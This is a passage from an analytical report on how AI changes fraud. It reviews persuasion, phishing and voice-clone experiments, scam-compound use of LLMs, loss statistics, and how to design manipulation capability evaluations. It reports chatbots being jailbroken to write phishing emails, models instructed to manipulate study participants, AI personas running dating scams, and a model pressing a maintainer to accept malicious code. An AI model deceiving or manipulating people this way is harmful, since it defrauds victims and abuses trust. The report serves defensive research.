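*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) describes a later test on older people. Of 108 senior volunteers, 11% (about 12 people) fell for phishing emails written by AI chatbots, and the true rate could be anywhere from 6% to 18%. The rate was lower than among the 2024 volunteers, but both the emails and the recipients differed, so the comparison doesn't show that older people are harder to deceive. The test also had no group that received emails written by people, so it can't measure uplift, meaning how much more an offender achieves with AI than with existing means.

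Neither trial's rate is directly comparable to the one success in 2,600 attempts implied by Gallup's survey, because the trials counted clicks rather than losses.

### Phone calls and cloned voices

Tests of automated calls have been less realistic. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, the 2024 paper that estimated the cost of such calls, reports a test in which 240 people took calls from an AI system that tried to extract sensitive information. Many gave it away, including some whom the researchers had explicitly warned about phone scams. But the participants were playing employees of an invented company, so the information was invented too. In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, Fang, Bowman and Kang played credulous victims themselves. The success rates they report indicate whether an agent can complete the steps of a scam, such as logging in to an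 account with stolen details, but not whether it can persuade anyone.

The staged calls to older people in Chicago remain a better guide to what people do when an unexpected caller asks for information. The caller was human, but the participants did not know the call was a test.

Cloned voices could make a pretext more convincing, especially when an offender poses as a relative. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) played recordings of real and cloned voices to listeners. When listeners heard a real voice and its clone, they thought both belonged to the same person about 80% of the time. They correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time, not far above guessing.

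It is unclear whether people would do better or worse in a real call. The listeners were calm and knew that some voices might be fake, unlike a parent who hears a child crying for help. But they were judging strangers, while a parent knows how the child talks and can ask a question that only the child could answer. Recognition tests therefore support the claim that a voice is no longer a safe check of identity, but they can't be used to forecast how many people would send money.

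### Changing people's opinions

Researchers have measured AI persuasion most thoroughly on political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) describes experiments in which people in the UK discussed politics with language models. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, reports that the experiments included more than 42,000 participants and 19 models, and that opinions moved by about 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single written message, depending on the model. Phishing studies that test one email may therefore understate what an AI system could achieve once someone replies.

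In those experiments, adapting the arguments to people's attitudes and demographics made little difference. This counts against the previous section's argument that AI could raise the victim density by finding a suitable story for each person. But choosing arguments for a policy is not quite the same as discovering that someone has lost a cat or is waiting for a parcel. The phishing trial, in which personalised emails got over four times as many clicks as ordinary ones, is closer to what an offender would do.

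The most demanding comparison of AI with human persuaders is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Participants rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it in writing for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They didn't know whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated. The human persuaders included the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional fundraisers, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The researchers offered most of them prizes of up to £1,000 and paid the debaters to study the issues in advance.

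| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

No individual human did better than the AI average. Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but it did not significantly improve their results.

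The AI's advantage depended on speed and volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and started in less than a second, while debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across all conditions, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation closely predicted how far opinions moved.

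An AI that poses as a lonely stranger on a dating app can't send 300-word replies instantly without revealing that it is an AI, so it would lose the advantage that beat the debaters. It would still have matched some of the best human persuaders in the world and had about twice the effect of randomly recruited people, and most offenders are presumably closer to the randomly recruited people in skill. The LLM in Gressel and colleagues' trial wrote short, informal messages, so its lead, if real, must have come from something else, such as constant attention. An AI posing as an investment adviser or a support desk could more freely send long answers full of figures.

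An AI's claims need not be true to persuade people. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. The share of a partner's claims that were wrong was almost unrelated to whether people felt that the partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested deliberate falsehood in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They had LLMs argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and people who heard the case for the conspiracy trusted AI more afterwards. A later correction reversed the effect, which is somewhat encouraging for fraud prevention, provided that the correction reaches victims before they pay.

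Results for one model don't necessarily apply to others. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in experiments with 19,145 people. Overall, the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok was the least.

Whether people think they are talking to a machine also affects how much they are persuaded. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which an LLM wrote all the replies but some participants believed that a person had. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people regard an AI's opinion as fixed, so they see little point in disputing it. This might help offenders who run a fake customer-service chatbot, but it would not help those who hide their use of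 AI.

### Real donations

Hackenburg and colleagues also ran an experiment with money, because people can change their opinions without giving anything up. They gave each of 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. Some talked to an AI and others to fundraisers from a British firm that had raised over £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence.

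The AI was therefore more than three times as effective, but the share of people who gave anything was only 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the fundraisers. The rest of the gain came from larger gifts. In a fraud, a higher share of people giving would mean more victims, and larger gifts would mean a greater loss per victim.

The human fundraisers were also handicapped, because they could not type while waiting for a reply and the researchers had turned off pasting for everyone. Real scam workers can copy from prepared scripts, so one with a good script might come closer to the AI than the fundraisers did.

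### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all these experiments, the researchers arranged a conversation on a chosen subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead studied ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot. A third group also used the unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

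Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single open conversation moved it by 21. In standard deviations, the shifts were 0.034 and 0.36, about a tenfold difference. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot make its users sit through an argument.

Fraud combines features of both conditions. The offender hides the purpose, as in the covert condition, but steers the conversation and eventually makes a direct request, as in the open one. The 1-point result is good evidence about a popular assistant that slips opinions into its answers, but much weaker evidence about an agent that uses every message to prepare a request for money.

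### From opinions and donations to fraud

The donation experiment is closer to fraud than the opinion studies are, because people gave away real money after about ten minutes with a stranger. But the money was a bonus they had just received, the charity was genuine and well known, and the AI's strategy was to explain how donations help. The average fraud victim in Gallup's data lost $4,371, thousands of times the most anyone in the experiment could give. People who are relaxed about giving away 50 pence may become careful when their savings are at stake, and the experiment did not test how well an AI persuades people who are being careful.

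A more basic limitation of opinion studies is that they measure belief, not compliance. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI had sizeable effects on both attitudes and political behaviour. But Hackenburg and colleagues, discussing that work, note that the two effects can be uncorrelated, and conversations dense with information were less effective at producing action. The most persuasive model in an opinion test may therefore not be the one that would take the most money. Similarly, Costello and colleagues found that their models increased people's belief in conspiracy theories but had little effect on the mock social media posts they wrote.

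Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure harmful choices directly in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. They studied 233 people making financial decisions, such as what to buy, and emotional ones, such as how to handle a conflict, and concluded that AI could manipulate them. This experiment is closer in purpose to fraud than a policy debate is, but the participants' savings were not at risk.

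Opinion effects also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After four and a half months, its effect on a new donation was no longer detectable. This fading is a serious problem for a campaign that needs votes in November. But in a short pretext fraud, the victim has to believe the story only until the bank sends the payment, and in a long fraud the agent can renew the belief every day.

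### Is AI manipulation of individuals a minor threat?

Several writers think that fears about AI manipulation are exaggerated, at least for now. Simon argues that getting someone's attention is much harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with an LLM and $100 by traditional methods. By that estimate, even very cheap conversation would save a campaign only a quarter to a half of its costs.

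In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for effects outside the laboratory and found hardly any. In one campaign for the 2026 American midterm elections, only 1.7% of targeted voters replied to the campaign's chatbots, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. Foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT attracted almost no real audience. Tadepalli argues that this is because participants in experiments have already agreed to pay attention, which is the hardest thing to get from anyone else.

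This is a strong argument for elections, and the trial by Velez and colleagues supports it, but fraud needs far fewer successes. If a million people received a message and responded as those voters did, about 17,000 would reply and 1,700 to 3,400 would stay for an hour. If each long conversation raised support by 21 percentage points, a campaign would gain about 360 to 710 supporters, too few to decide most elections. If 5% of those who stayed (an invented figure) instead paid a fraudster Gallup's mean loss, 85 to 170 victims would lose $370,000 to $740,000 in total. At $0.20 each, all 17,000 conversations would cost the offender $3,400.

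Lying also makes it easier to get attention. A campaign has to talk about politics, while a fraudster can pose as the recipient's bank, a recruiter or an attractive stranger. In GASA's survey, 35% of adults had interacted with a scammer within a year. Tadepalli limits his argument to politics and social media, and Simon separates persuasion, which offers reasons people can examine, from manipulation by deceit. Neither shows that AI fraud is a minor threat.

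In these experiments, AI also failed to persuade many people. More than half of Gressel and colleagues' participants declined to install a free app after a week of friendly conversation. Among people who opposed a policy at the start, 52% still didn't support it after Hackenburg and colleagues' AI had argued for it. During a cybersecurity test in summer 2026, a model tried to persuade an open-source maintainer to accept malicious code, but the AI Security Institute points out that incidents like this don't show how effective such influence is.

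There is good evidence that current models are at least as persuasive in written conversation as a typical human offender. The evidence that they would obtain more money from the same people is thin, and rests largely on six more app installations in one small trial. Most of the increase in losses that a forecaster can defend today therefore comes from offenders being able to afford more conversations. Greater persuasiveness is a separate, less certain addition.

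The table lists the main experiments by the stage of fraud each comes closest to testing. Participants could not lose their own savings in any of them.

| Experiment | Closest stage | Design | People | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues (2024) | Contact | Emails by AI, by experts and from ordinary phishing | 101 | Clicked a link: 54%, 54% and 12% |
| Heiding and Lermen (2025) | Contact | AI-written emails to older volunteers, with no human comparison | 108 | Fell for an email: 11% |
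| Automated phone calls (2024) | Extraction of information | AI calls to people playing employees | 240 | Many disclosed invented company data |
| Gressel and colleagues | Trust-building, then a request | One human and one LLM partner each for seven days | 22 | Installed an app: 46% for the LLM, 18% for the human |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, opinions | Trust-building, loosely | One written conversation with an AI or a human | 4,055 | Opinion shift: about 13 points for AI, at most 9.7 for any group of humans |
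| Costello and colleagues | Trust-building, loosely | AI argues for or against a conspiracy theory | 3,996 | Belief rose or fell substantially |
| Velez and colleagues | None directly | Eight weeks of covert persuasion or one open conversation | 3,160 | Opinion shift: 1 point or 21 points |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, donations | Extraction, loosely | One written conversation, then a choice about a £1 bonus | 2,888 | Extra donation: 21.3p for AI, 6.6p for fundraisers |

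## Checking the predictions against what fraud groups do

The experiments suggest that AI will add to fraud losses mainly by making conversation affordable. Evidence from fraud groups fits the early part of that forecast. In 2024 and 2025, workers in scam compounds used AI every day but still ran the conversations themselves. By September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had described dating frauds in which AI did most of the talking. Nobody knows how much either practice has added to losses, and the most widely quoted figures don't measure it.

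### AI as an assistant in the compounds

Gressel and colleagues interviewed their 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Low-level scammers made up 115 of them, most of them survivors of trafficking, and the other 30 had senior or specialist jobs, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist. The researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and field contacts and interviewed only people who were safe, so the sample probably underrepresents people still working in the most closely guarded compounds.

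The clearest evidence of how fraud groups divide their work comes from a division of about 300 people in Myanmar. Trafficked workers sketched its floor plans, and personnel staff confirmed the numbers. About 87% of the staff contacted targets and built trust with them, while the other 13% handled extraction, management, money laundering and technical systems. Automation could therefore save the most labour in contact and trust-building, but these figures come from one division and don't prove that software could do everything the 87% did.

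The researchers asked more about AI from late 2024, and all 34 insiders they interviewed in this period said they used it daily. Workers pasted a victim's messages into ChatGPT and copied back a suggested reply, a translation or a more polished version of their own draft. At least three-quarters of the 34 described these uses, and the same was true of face-swapping in short video calls. Fewer than 35% described trials of automation, such as using a model to vary opening messages or to answer several victims at once. There were reports of automated contact, but none of an LLM agent handling all of the trust-building or running a fraud from start to finish.

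Forecasts that compare human labour with full automation leave out this intermediate stage, which may account for much of the gain. In the example based on Herley's model, cutting the cost of a wasted conversation from $20 to $0.20 raised the number of victims per million people from 358 to 985. If AI assistance let each worker handle ten times as many conversations while still sending every message themselves, the cost would fall to $2 and the number of victims would rise to 818. That rise is almost three-quarters of the full increase.

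One worker's records suggest that such ratios are realistic. *Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026) describes Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man trafficked to a compound in Myanmar. He typically chatted with more than 100 people at once, using software built with American AI models. The records he smuggled out show that he targeted about 50,000 people in a month. Even working 16 hours a day without a break, he would have had about 35 seconds for each person on average, so he can have given most of them very little attention.

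His targets lived in at least 17 countries and included a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan and a tailor in Kurdistan. This fits the prediction that fraud would spread to more languages, though translation alone was enough to cause that spread.

### Why people kept control of extraction

Once workers had won a victim's trust, they had to hand the person over to senior staff. Insiders said their bosses considered taking the money too important to leave to software, because a mistake could waste weeks of preparation. The senior staff member has to respond to the victim's doubts as they arise, while colleagues adjust the fake trading platform and launder the payments.

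The economics point the same way. Suppose that a trusting victim is worth $50,000 if extraction succeeds, and that a specialist spends ten hours on the task at $50 an hour. Software could save at most $500 per victim. If it lowered the chance of success by more than one percentage point, the offender would lose money by using it. But if software raised the chance by two points, it would bring in an extra $1,000 per victim, and the offender would have a reason to replace even a cheap specialist. (These numbers are invented.)

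Gressel and colleagues expect humans to keep doing the extraction. That is plausible for frauds involving large investments, where each victim is worth a specialist's time, but less plausible for frauds that collect many small payments.

### Coerced labour and falling model prices

Insiders said cost was the main barrier to full automation, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than using a commercial model through its API, the connection that lets other software use it. Gressel and colleagues give no prices, but the claim is credible. A compound that already houses and guards its workers pays little for another hour of their time, while API providers generally charge for every message a model reads or writes. Compounds also recover some of their costs by charging workers inflated prices for amenities, and one insider reported a bill for "breathing seaside air". Compounds got much of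 the benefit of automation without API fees because workers copied text in and out of ordinary consumer accounts.

Newer evidence suggests that the comparison has reversed. *Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026) measured the cost of running romance scams with AI agents in a simulated online environment. The safety features of the most advanced models worked, and very small models weren't capable enough to run the scams alone. But medium-sized open models, which anyone can download and use, could, and they cut costs by more than 90% compared with human labour in scam centres. The simulation can't show whether real people would pay, so this is evidence about the cost of a conversation, not victim density.

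Fraud groups would have different reasons to replace workers with a cheaper AI model. Compounds already pay so little for labour that switching would gain them fewer extra victims than it would gain small groups without captive workers. Compounds may care more about avoiding police raids than about reaching more victims, since software needs no dormitories or guards. The compound interviews provide little evidence about the small groups.

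### What victims report about AI

In 2025, the FBI for the first time counted complaints that mention AI. There were 22,364, about 2% of all complaints, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all losses.

| Category | Complaints mentioning AI | Share of category's complaints | Losses | Share of category's losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Employment | 691 | 2.8% | $13 million | 3.5% |
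| Confidence/romance | 626 | 2.7% | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Tech/customer support | 574 | 1.2% | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | 0.8% | $7 million | 0.9% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30 million | 1.0% |
| All complaints | 22,364 | 2.2% | $893 million | 4.3% |

The shares for individual categories may be too low. The FBI says every complaint has exactly one crime type, but its full breakdown of AI complaints by type adds up to only 13,496 complaints and $799 million.

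Complaints that mention AI had an average loss of about $39,900, compared with $20,700 for all complaints. Investment fraud makes up a much larger share of the AI complaints, so this difference doesn't show that AI doubles losses. Excluding investment fraud, the averages are about $14,500 for complaints that mention AI and $13,100 for all complaints.

The label is broad, since the FBI applies it when the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". A complaint about a fake trading platform that promised profits from an AI system would count, even if people had written every message. Such complaints could account for part of the large investment figure.

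Gallup found a much higher share. Among 472 people whose households had lost money to a scam in 2025, 12% said the scam included AI or a deepfake. The margin of error is 5.2 points, which puts the share of all victims who would say so between about 7% and 17%. Gallup asked every respondent about AI, whereas the FBI depends on what people choose to mention. If 12% of the FBI's 452,868 complaints about cyber-enabled fraud had mentioned AI, that would be about 54,000 complaints, more than twice the number of AI-related complaints the FBI counted across all types of crime.

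Neither figure measures how often offenders use AI, because victims can seldom tell. A reply that an LLM drafted and a person sent looks like any other. In the seven-day trust experiment, only one of 22 participants worked out unaided that a partner was an AI. Victims can also suspect AI when none was used, perhaps because a video call was blurred or they had read about deepfakes. Some may find it less embarrassing to have fallen for advanced technology than for an ordinary lie.

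These errors can produce the same survey result from very different realities:

reported share = share using AI × share of those recognised + share not using AI × share of those wrongly suspected

Suppose that offenders use AI in 60% of scams, and that victims recognise it in 15% of those and wrongly suspect it in 7.5% of the rest. Victims would then report AI in 9% + 3% = 12% of all scams. Now suppose that offenders use AI in only 5% of scams, and that victims recognise it in half of those and wrongly suspect it in 10% of the rest. Victims would report AI in 2.5% + 9.5% of all scams, which is also 12%.

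Victims' reports almost certainly miss most of the AI use, at least in romance baiting. In the compound interviews, every insider asked about AI used it daily, while only 3% of romance complaints and 6% of investment complaints mentioned it. The FBI says the gap between $632 million and total investment losses of more than $8 billion demonstrates that many victims don't realise AI may be involved. The gap alone can't demonstrate that, since it would look the same if offenders rarely used AI.

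Scaling up the FBI's figure is also a mistake. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) repeats a Consumer Federation of America estimate that AI-enabled fraud cost $6.3 billion. That estimate is the FBI's $893 million multiplied by the federation's usual factor of 7.1. The multiplication can't correct for victims who file a complaint without knowing that AI was involved.

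### What AI companies' threat reports can establish

AI companies see some misuse that victims can't. Their threat reports describe accounts they have caught and are good evidence that a practice exists. The reports can't show how common the practice is, because each company sees only its own service, detects only part of the misuse there and chooses which cases to publish. A company may also be unable to tell whether any victims paid.

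Anthropic's findings from September 2026 describe something the compound insiders had not reported. According to iMagazine's *Przerażająca ewolucja oszustw randkowych* (2026), AI held the conversations with victims, and a person stepped in only briefly as a "layer of authenticity". KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps* (2026) reports that more than 4,700 AI personas on fake dating apps had interacted with 25,000 people. *AI has officially entered the dating scam business* (El Khyat, 2026), which appears to describe the same network, mentions users buying virtual coins to keep a conversation going.

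This design removes the main obstacle to automation in the compounds, because an app that sells coins collects money throughout the conversation and needs no specialist to persuade anyone to make a large investment. It also fits the prediction that cheap conversation would make small payments worth pursuing. But 25,000 people is only half the number that Koorimannil targeted in a month, and these accounts include no figures for how many of the 25,000 bought coins or how much they spent.

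Other organisations sometimes cite a threat report as evidence for more than it describes. INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026) cites Anthropic's threat report of August 2025 to support its warning that AI agents can run entire fraud campaigns. The steps it lists include breaking into computer systems, selecting valuable data, calculating a ransom and writing the ransom note. This is extortion with stolen data, which shows that an agent can carry out a long criminal task but not that it can win a stranger's trust and talk them into paying. INTERPOL also reports that criminal marketplaces sell chatbots for grooming victims, which shows that the sellers expect to find buyers, but not that the chatbots work.

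### Where the figure of 4.5 comes from

INTERPOL claims in its assessment that AI-enabled fraud is an estimated 4.5 times more profitable than fraud without AI. Its press release omits the word "estimated". For this figure, the assessment cites a blog post by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. Chainalysis's head of cyber threat intelligence explained the calculation to a US Senate committee in *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (2026).

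Chainalysis looked for scam operations that had made visible cryptocurrency payments to Chinese vendors of AI tools, such as face-swapping software and LLMs. These operations took an average of $3.2 million each, about 4.5 times the $719,000 average for operations without such payments. Both averages are revenue before expenses.

The comparison group also includes scammers who use AI. Burns Koven acknowledges that many scammers buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels, which Chainalysis can't see. If AI does raise revenue, these hidden users make the ratio too low.

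A larger problem is that successful operations can afford more tools. Suppose that AI has no effect, and that large operations take $5 million each and small ones $500,000. If 60% of the operations that pay AI vendors are large, but only 5% of the others are, the operations that pay would still average $3.2 million and the others $725,000, a ratio of 4.4.

Other figures in the testimony suggest that this does happen. Scams that used purchased phishing kits were 688 times "more effective in dollar terms" than regular scams, and those that used social media accounts bought in bulk were 238 times more effective. The buyers were probably already running much bigger operations, since a kit of website templates is unlikely to multiply an offender's income by 688.

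The daily figures are the most useful part of the comparison. Operations linked to AI vendors had a median revenue of $4,838 a day and an average of 35.1 transfers, compared with $518 and 3.89 for the others. Both figures are about nine times higher for the AI-linked operations, so revenue per transfer is similar, at roughly $138 and $133. These amounts are approximate because they divide a median by an average. Burns Koven suggests that AI makes the larger scams more persuasive, but the figures fit better with operations that collect more payments of about the same size. The 4.5 figure isn't a reliable estimate of uplift from AI, because nobody has compared operations of similar size with and without AI, or the same operations before and after they adopted it.

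### Signs of a real shift

If automated conversation makes small sums worth pursuing, the average loss per victim should fall while total losses rise. This may already be happening in cryptocurrency investment fraud, where complaints to the FBI rose by 48% in 2025 and losses by 25%, so the loss per complaint fell by about 16%. But among people aged 60 and over, the average loss in all investment fraud rose by 7%, from about $194,000 to $208,000. A publicity campaign that encourages people to report small losses could also lower the average loss per complaint, so a repeated survey like Gallup's would test the prediction better than complaints do.

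To test the prediction that opening messages will become more plausible, researchers could sample reported messages from each year and ask people who don't know the dates to rate how plausible each story is. The researchers would have to correct the spelling and grammar first, so that the raters judged only the story.

Growth in smaller languages would be more convincing if losses rose as well as contacts. Koorimannil's records show that a compound can already reach people in 17 countries, but a message in Kyrgyz costs almost nothing to send. If losses to long conversational frauds grew faster in countries whose languages few offenders speak than in English-speaking countries, that would be evidence of a shift. National totals can also change for other reasons. INTERPOL reports that fraud losses in Singapore fell in 2025 even though AI tools were spreading.

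Staffing may be the sign investigators are least likely to misread, if they compare it with revenue. In the Myanmar division, nearly seven people worked on contact and trust-building for every one in the other roles. If software replaced the contact and trust-building workers, that ratio should fall while payments held steady or grew. A fall in both would suggest successful raids. The industry still appears to depend on large numbers of people. UNICRI (2026), the United Nations institute for research on crime and justice, gives an estimate of at least 300,000 people in the compounds, and INTERPOL found that the number of nationalities among trafficked workers rose from 66 in early 2025 to nearly 80 by the end of the year.

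Researchers can check this from payment records, without entering a compound. Chainalysis found that since about 2022, payments to romance-baiting scams have dropped noticeably during the seven-day Chinese New Year holiday, presumably because the people running them take time off. If software took over the conversations, the drop should shrink, but some of it would remain as long as specialists still handled extraction.

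## Designing and judging a capability evaluation

Payment records and staffing can show a change in fraud only after offenders have made it. A capability evaluation, which tests what an AI model can do, should warn a developer before the model is released. For fraud, the test has to measure how well the model deceives or persuades people. Its designer chooses the stage of fraud to test, the outcome, the participants, the comparison, the duration and the obstacles. Anyone checking another organisation's test can review the same choices in the same order.

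### The stage and the outcome

Most tests cover one stage of a fraud. The designer should state which part of the loss calculation the test informs: the share of people reached, the share of those who pay, the number of payments or the size of each payment. Clicks on a phishing email, for example, measure contact and reveal little about extraction, the stage where victims pay. When a report doesn't specify the stage, readers tend to mistake its success rate for that of a whole fraud. A rate hundreds of times higher than in real fraud is a warning sign of this mistake.

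The outcome can be anything from a rating to a payment, and each has its own blind spot.

| Outcome | What it can hide | How this shows in the results |
|---|---|---|
| Rated persuasiveness | Raters judge how good a message is and may be wrong about its effect | Highly rated messages change behaviour no more than others |
| Opinion | People can change their minds without acting | Opinions move but donations don't |
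| Trust | People can trust someone and still refuse to pay | Trust scores are high and compliance is low |
| A harmless act | Complying costs nothing | Many people in the comparison group comply too |
| Information | Some details are useless to an offender | The rate drops when researchers count only usable details |
| Money | The sum may be trivial or a windfall | Compliance falls as the sum rises |

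Ratings are the cheapest outcome to collect because a language model can supply them. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) cites research in which models' judgements of persuasiveness correlated fairly well with people's. But the Exeter prize-draw experiment suggests that people are poor judges of what influences them.

The largest developer study so far shows how much the results depend on which outcome is measured. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments by Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, or read one-sided information cards. The researchers instructed one version of the model to use particular manipulative techniques and gave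 another only a hidden goal. Afterwards, participants could take a step such as signing a petition, and could give up part of a bonus.

On all three subjects, the model with manipulative instructions reversed more people's initial preferences than the cards did. It also led more people to commit money, but only on the subject of investments. An evaluation that measured only opinions would have missed this difference between subjects.

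Even the investment result doesn't measure a loss. Participants could keep an extra bonus of about $1 or stake it and either double it, get it back or lose half. If the three outcomes were equally likely, a staked dollar would return $1.17 on average, so accepting was reasonable. In a test of fraud, complying has to go against the participant's interests.

### The participants and the comparison

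Most people who join online studies for pay trust the researchers, and some will do what a persuader asks because they think the study requires it. High compliance in the comparison group is a sign of this. Online samples also include few people who have dementia or rarely use a computer, so they can miss groups that lose a lot of money per victim.

Results from one country may not apply elsewhere. Akbulut and colleagues found a significant difference in 22 of 24 tests comparing India with Britain or the United States. On policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to commit money even though their existing beliefs strengthened less often. Ranking countries by changes in belief would therefore have been a poor way to predict where people would commit money.

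What an evaluation measures depends on the comparison it uses. Comparing people exposed to the model with a group that has no contact with AI shows whether the model has any effect. Comparing the model with a layperson shows whether it is better than an untrained offender. Only a comparison with a trained operator using a script comes close to measuring uplift, because fraud groups already have such operators. Even this comparison is becoming outdated, since workers in scam compounds use AI to draft and translate their messages. The best baseline for measuring a new model's uplift is therefore an operator using an older model.

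A model looks more dangerous when an evaluation compares it with less persuasive material. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the health cards used for comparison were unusually persuasive, which may partly explain why the model seemed least effective on that subject. The researchers also report effects as odds ratios. An odds ratio of 2 can mean a rise from 1% to 2% or from 50% to 67%, so an assessor needs the underlying percentages as well.

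If ten human operators each talk to 40 participants, the 400 results are not independent, because some operators are better than others. If results for the same operator have a correlation of 0.05, the effective sample is 400 ÷ (1 + 39 × 0.05), or about 136. Ignoring this correlation will overstate the certainty of the results. Hiring more operators increases the effective sample more than giving each one more conversations.

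### The duration and the obstacles

A ten-minute conversation can represent a fake call from a bank but not a romance fraud, because it is too short to show trust growing over weeks or the mistakes an agent makes as its story gets longer. To show these effects, researchers need a longer test and have to report compliance and suspicion at several points during it. They should also include everyone who started in the results, because people who leave early may be the ones who became suspicious.

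Real victims can hang up, search for the company's name or ask a relative, and their bank may question the payment. Experiments usually remove these obstacles to fraud, sometimes on purpose. Akbulut and colleagues invented the charities in their policy experiments and barred participants from leaving the browser window, so that nobody could look the charities up. This protected the cover story but removed one of the simplest defences against fraud.

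If a report never mentions anyone checking a claim or asking for advice, the test probably made it impossible. Omitting real-world obstacles like these can greatly inflate a forecast. Suppose that 46% of participants comply after a week of conversation. If, to use invented figures, only 2% of strangers would have kept talking for a week and banks stop a third of the payments, the share who lose money is 0.46 × 0.02 × 0.67, or about 0.6%. Researchers can measure the effect of such obstacles by adding them one at a time, for example by letting half the participants consult a friend.

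### How many people a test needs

The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 7.85 comes from two conventions: an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size (the test's power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. For a rise in payments from 1% to 2%, the sum in brackets is 0.0099 + 0.0196 = 0.0295. Multiplying by 7.85 and dividing by 0.01² gives about 2,300.

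| Success rates compared | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 18% and 46% | 40 |
| 18% and 30% | 195 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% and 1.5% | 7,700 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |

The first row uses the rates from the seven-day trust experiment, in which 22 people each dealt with an LLM and a human. Testing everyone with both partners reduces the number of participants needed. If a person's two decisions were unrelated, about 45 people would be enough instead of 80, which is still twice as many as took part. Planning the next trial around a gap of 28 points would also be risky. Small studies reach statistical significance mostly when chance has enlarged the difference, so first results tend to be exaggerated. If the true rates are 18% and 30%, a trial with 40 people per group would usually miss the difference.

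*Synthetic Trust Attacks* (Ashraf, 2026) cites the 46% and 18% figures as direct evidence that AI already outperforms human operators, but doesn't give the number of participants. The paper proposes to test this further with a database of reported incidents. Such a database can't provide a reliable compliance rate, because most people who ignore or refuse an offender leave no record.

If none of the n people in a test pay, the true payment rate could still be as high as about 3/n. With 300 participants, that is 1%, which would mean 10,000 victims among a million people contacted.

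### When a few people account for most losses

An average success rate weights all participants equally, but fraud losses come from a small share of the population. In the earlier example, all payments came from a persuadable 1% of people, and a tactic raised the share of that group who paid from 10% to 30%. If a new model had the same effect, the number of participants needed to detect it would depend on the population they were recruited from.

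| People recruited | Share who pay with the old and new model | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| General population | 0.1% and 0.3% | 7,800 |
| People who answered an opening message | 1.4% and 4.2% | 540 |
| Highly persuadable people only | 10% and 30% | 60 |

Recruiting people who have answered a message is the most practical option, because offenders select their targets the same way and nobody has a reliable test for persuadability. To turn the result into a forecast, the assessor also needs to know what share of the population would answer.

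An average can even rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose model A persuades 12% of ordinary participants and 10% of persuadable ones to install an app, while model B persuades 8% and 40%. If 5% of the sample is persuadable, A's average is 11.9% and B's is 9.6%. But if only persuadable people would go on to pay, B would produce four times as many victims. Researchers should therefore report results separately for groups they name in advance, such as people who have paid a fraudster before or who know little about scams. If they look for responsive groups only after seeing the data, they will find some by chance.

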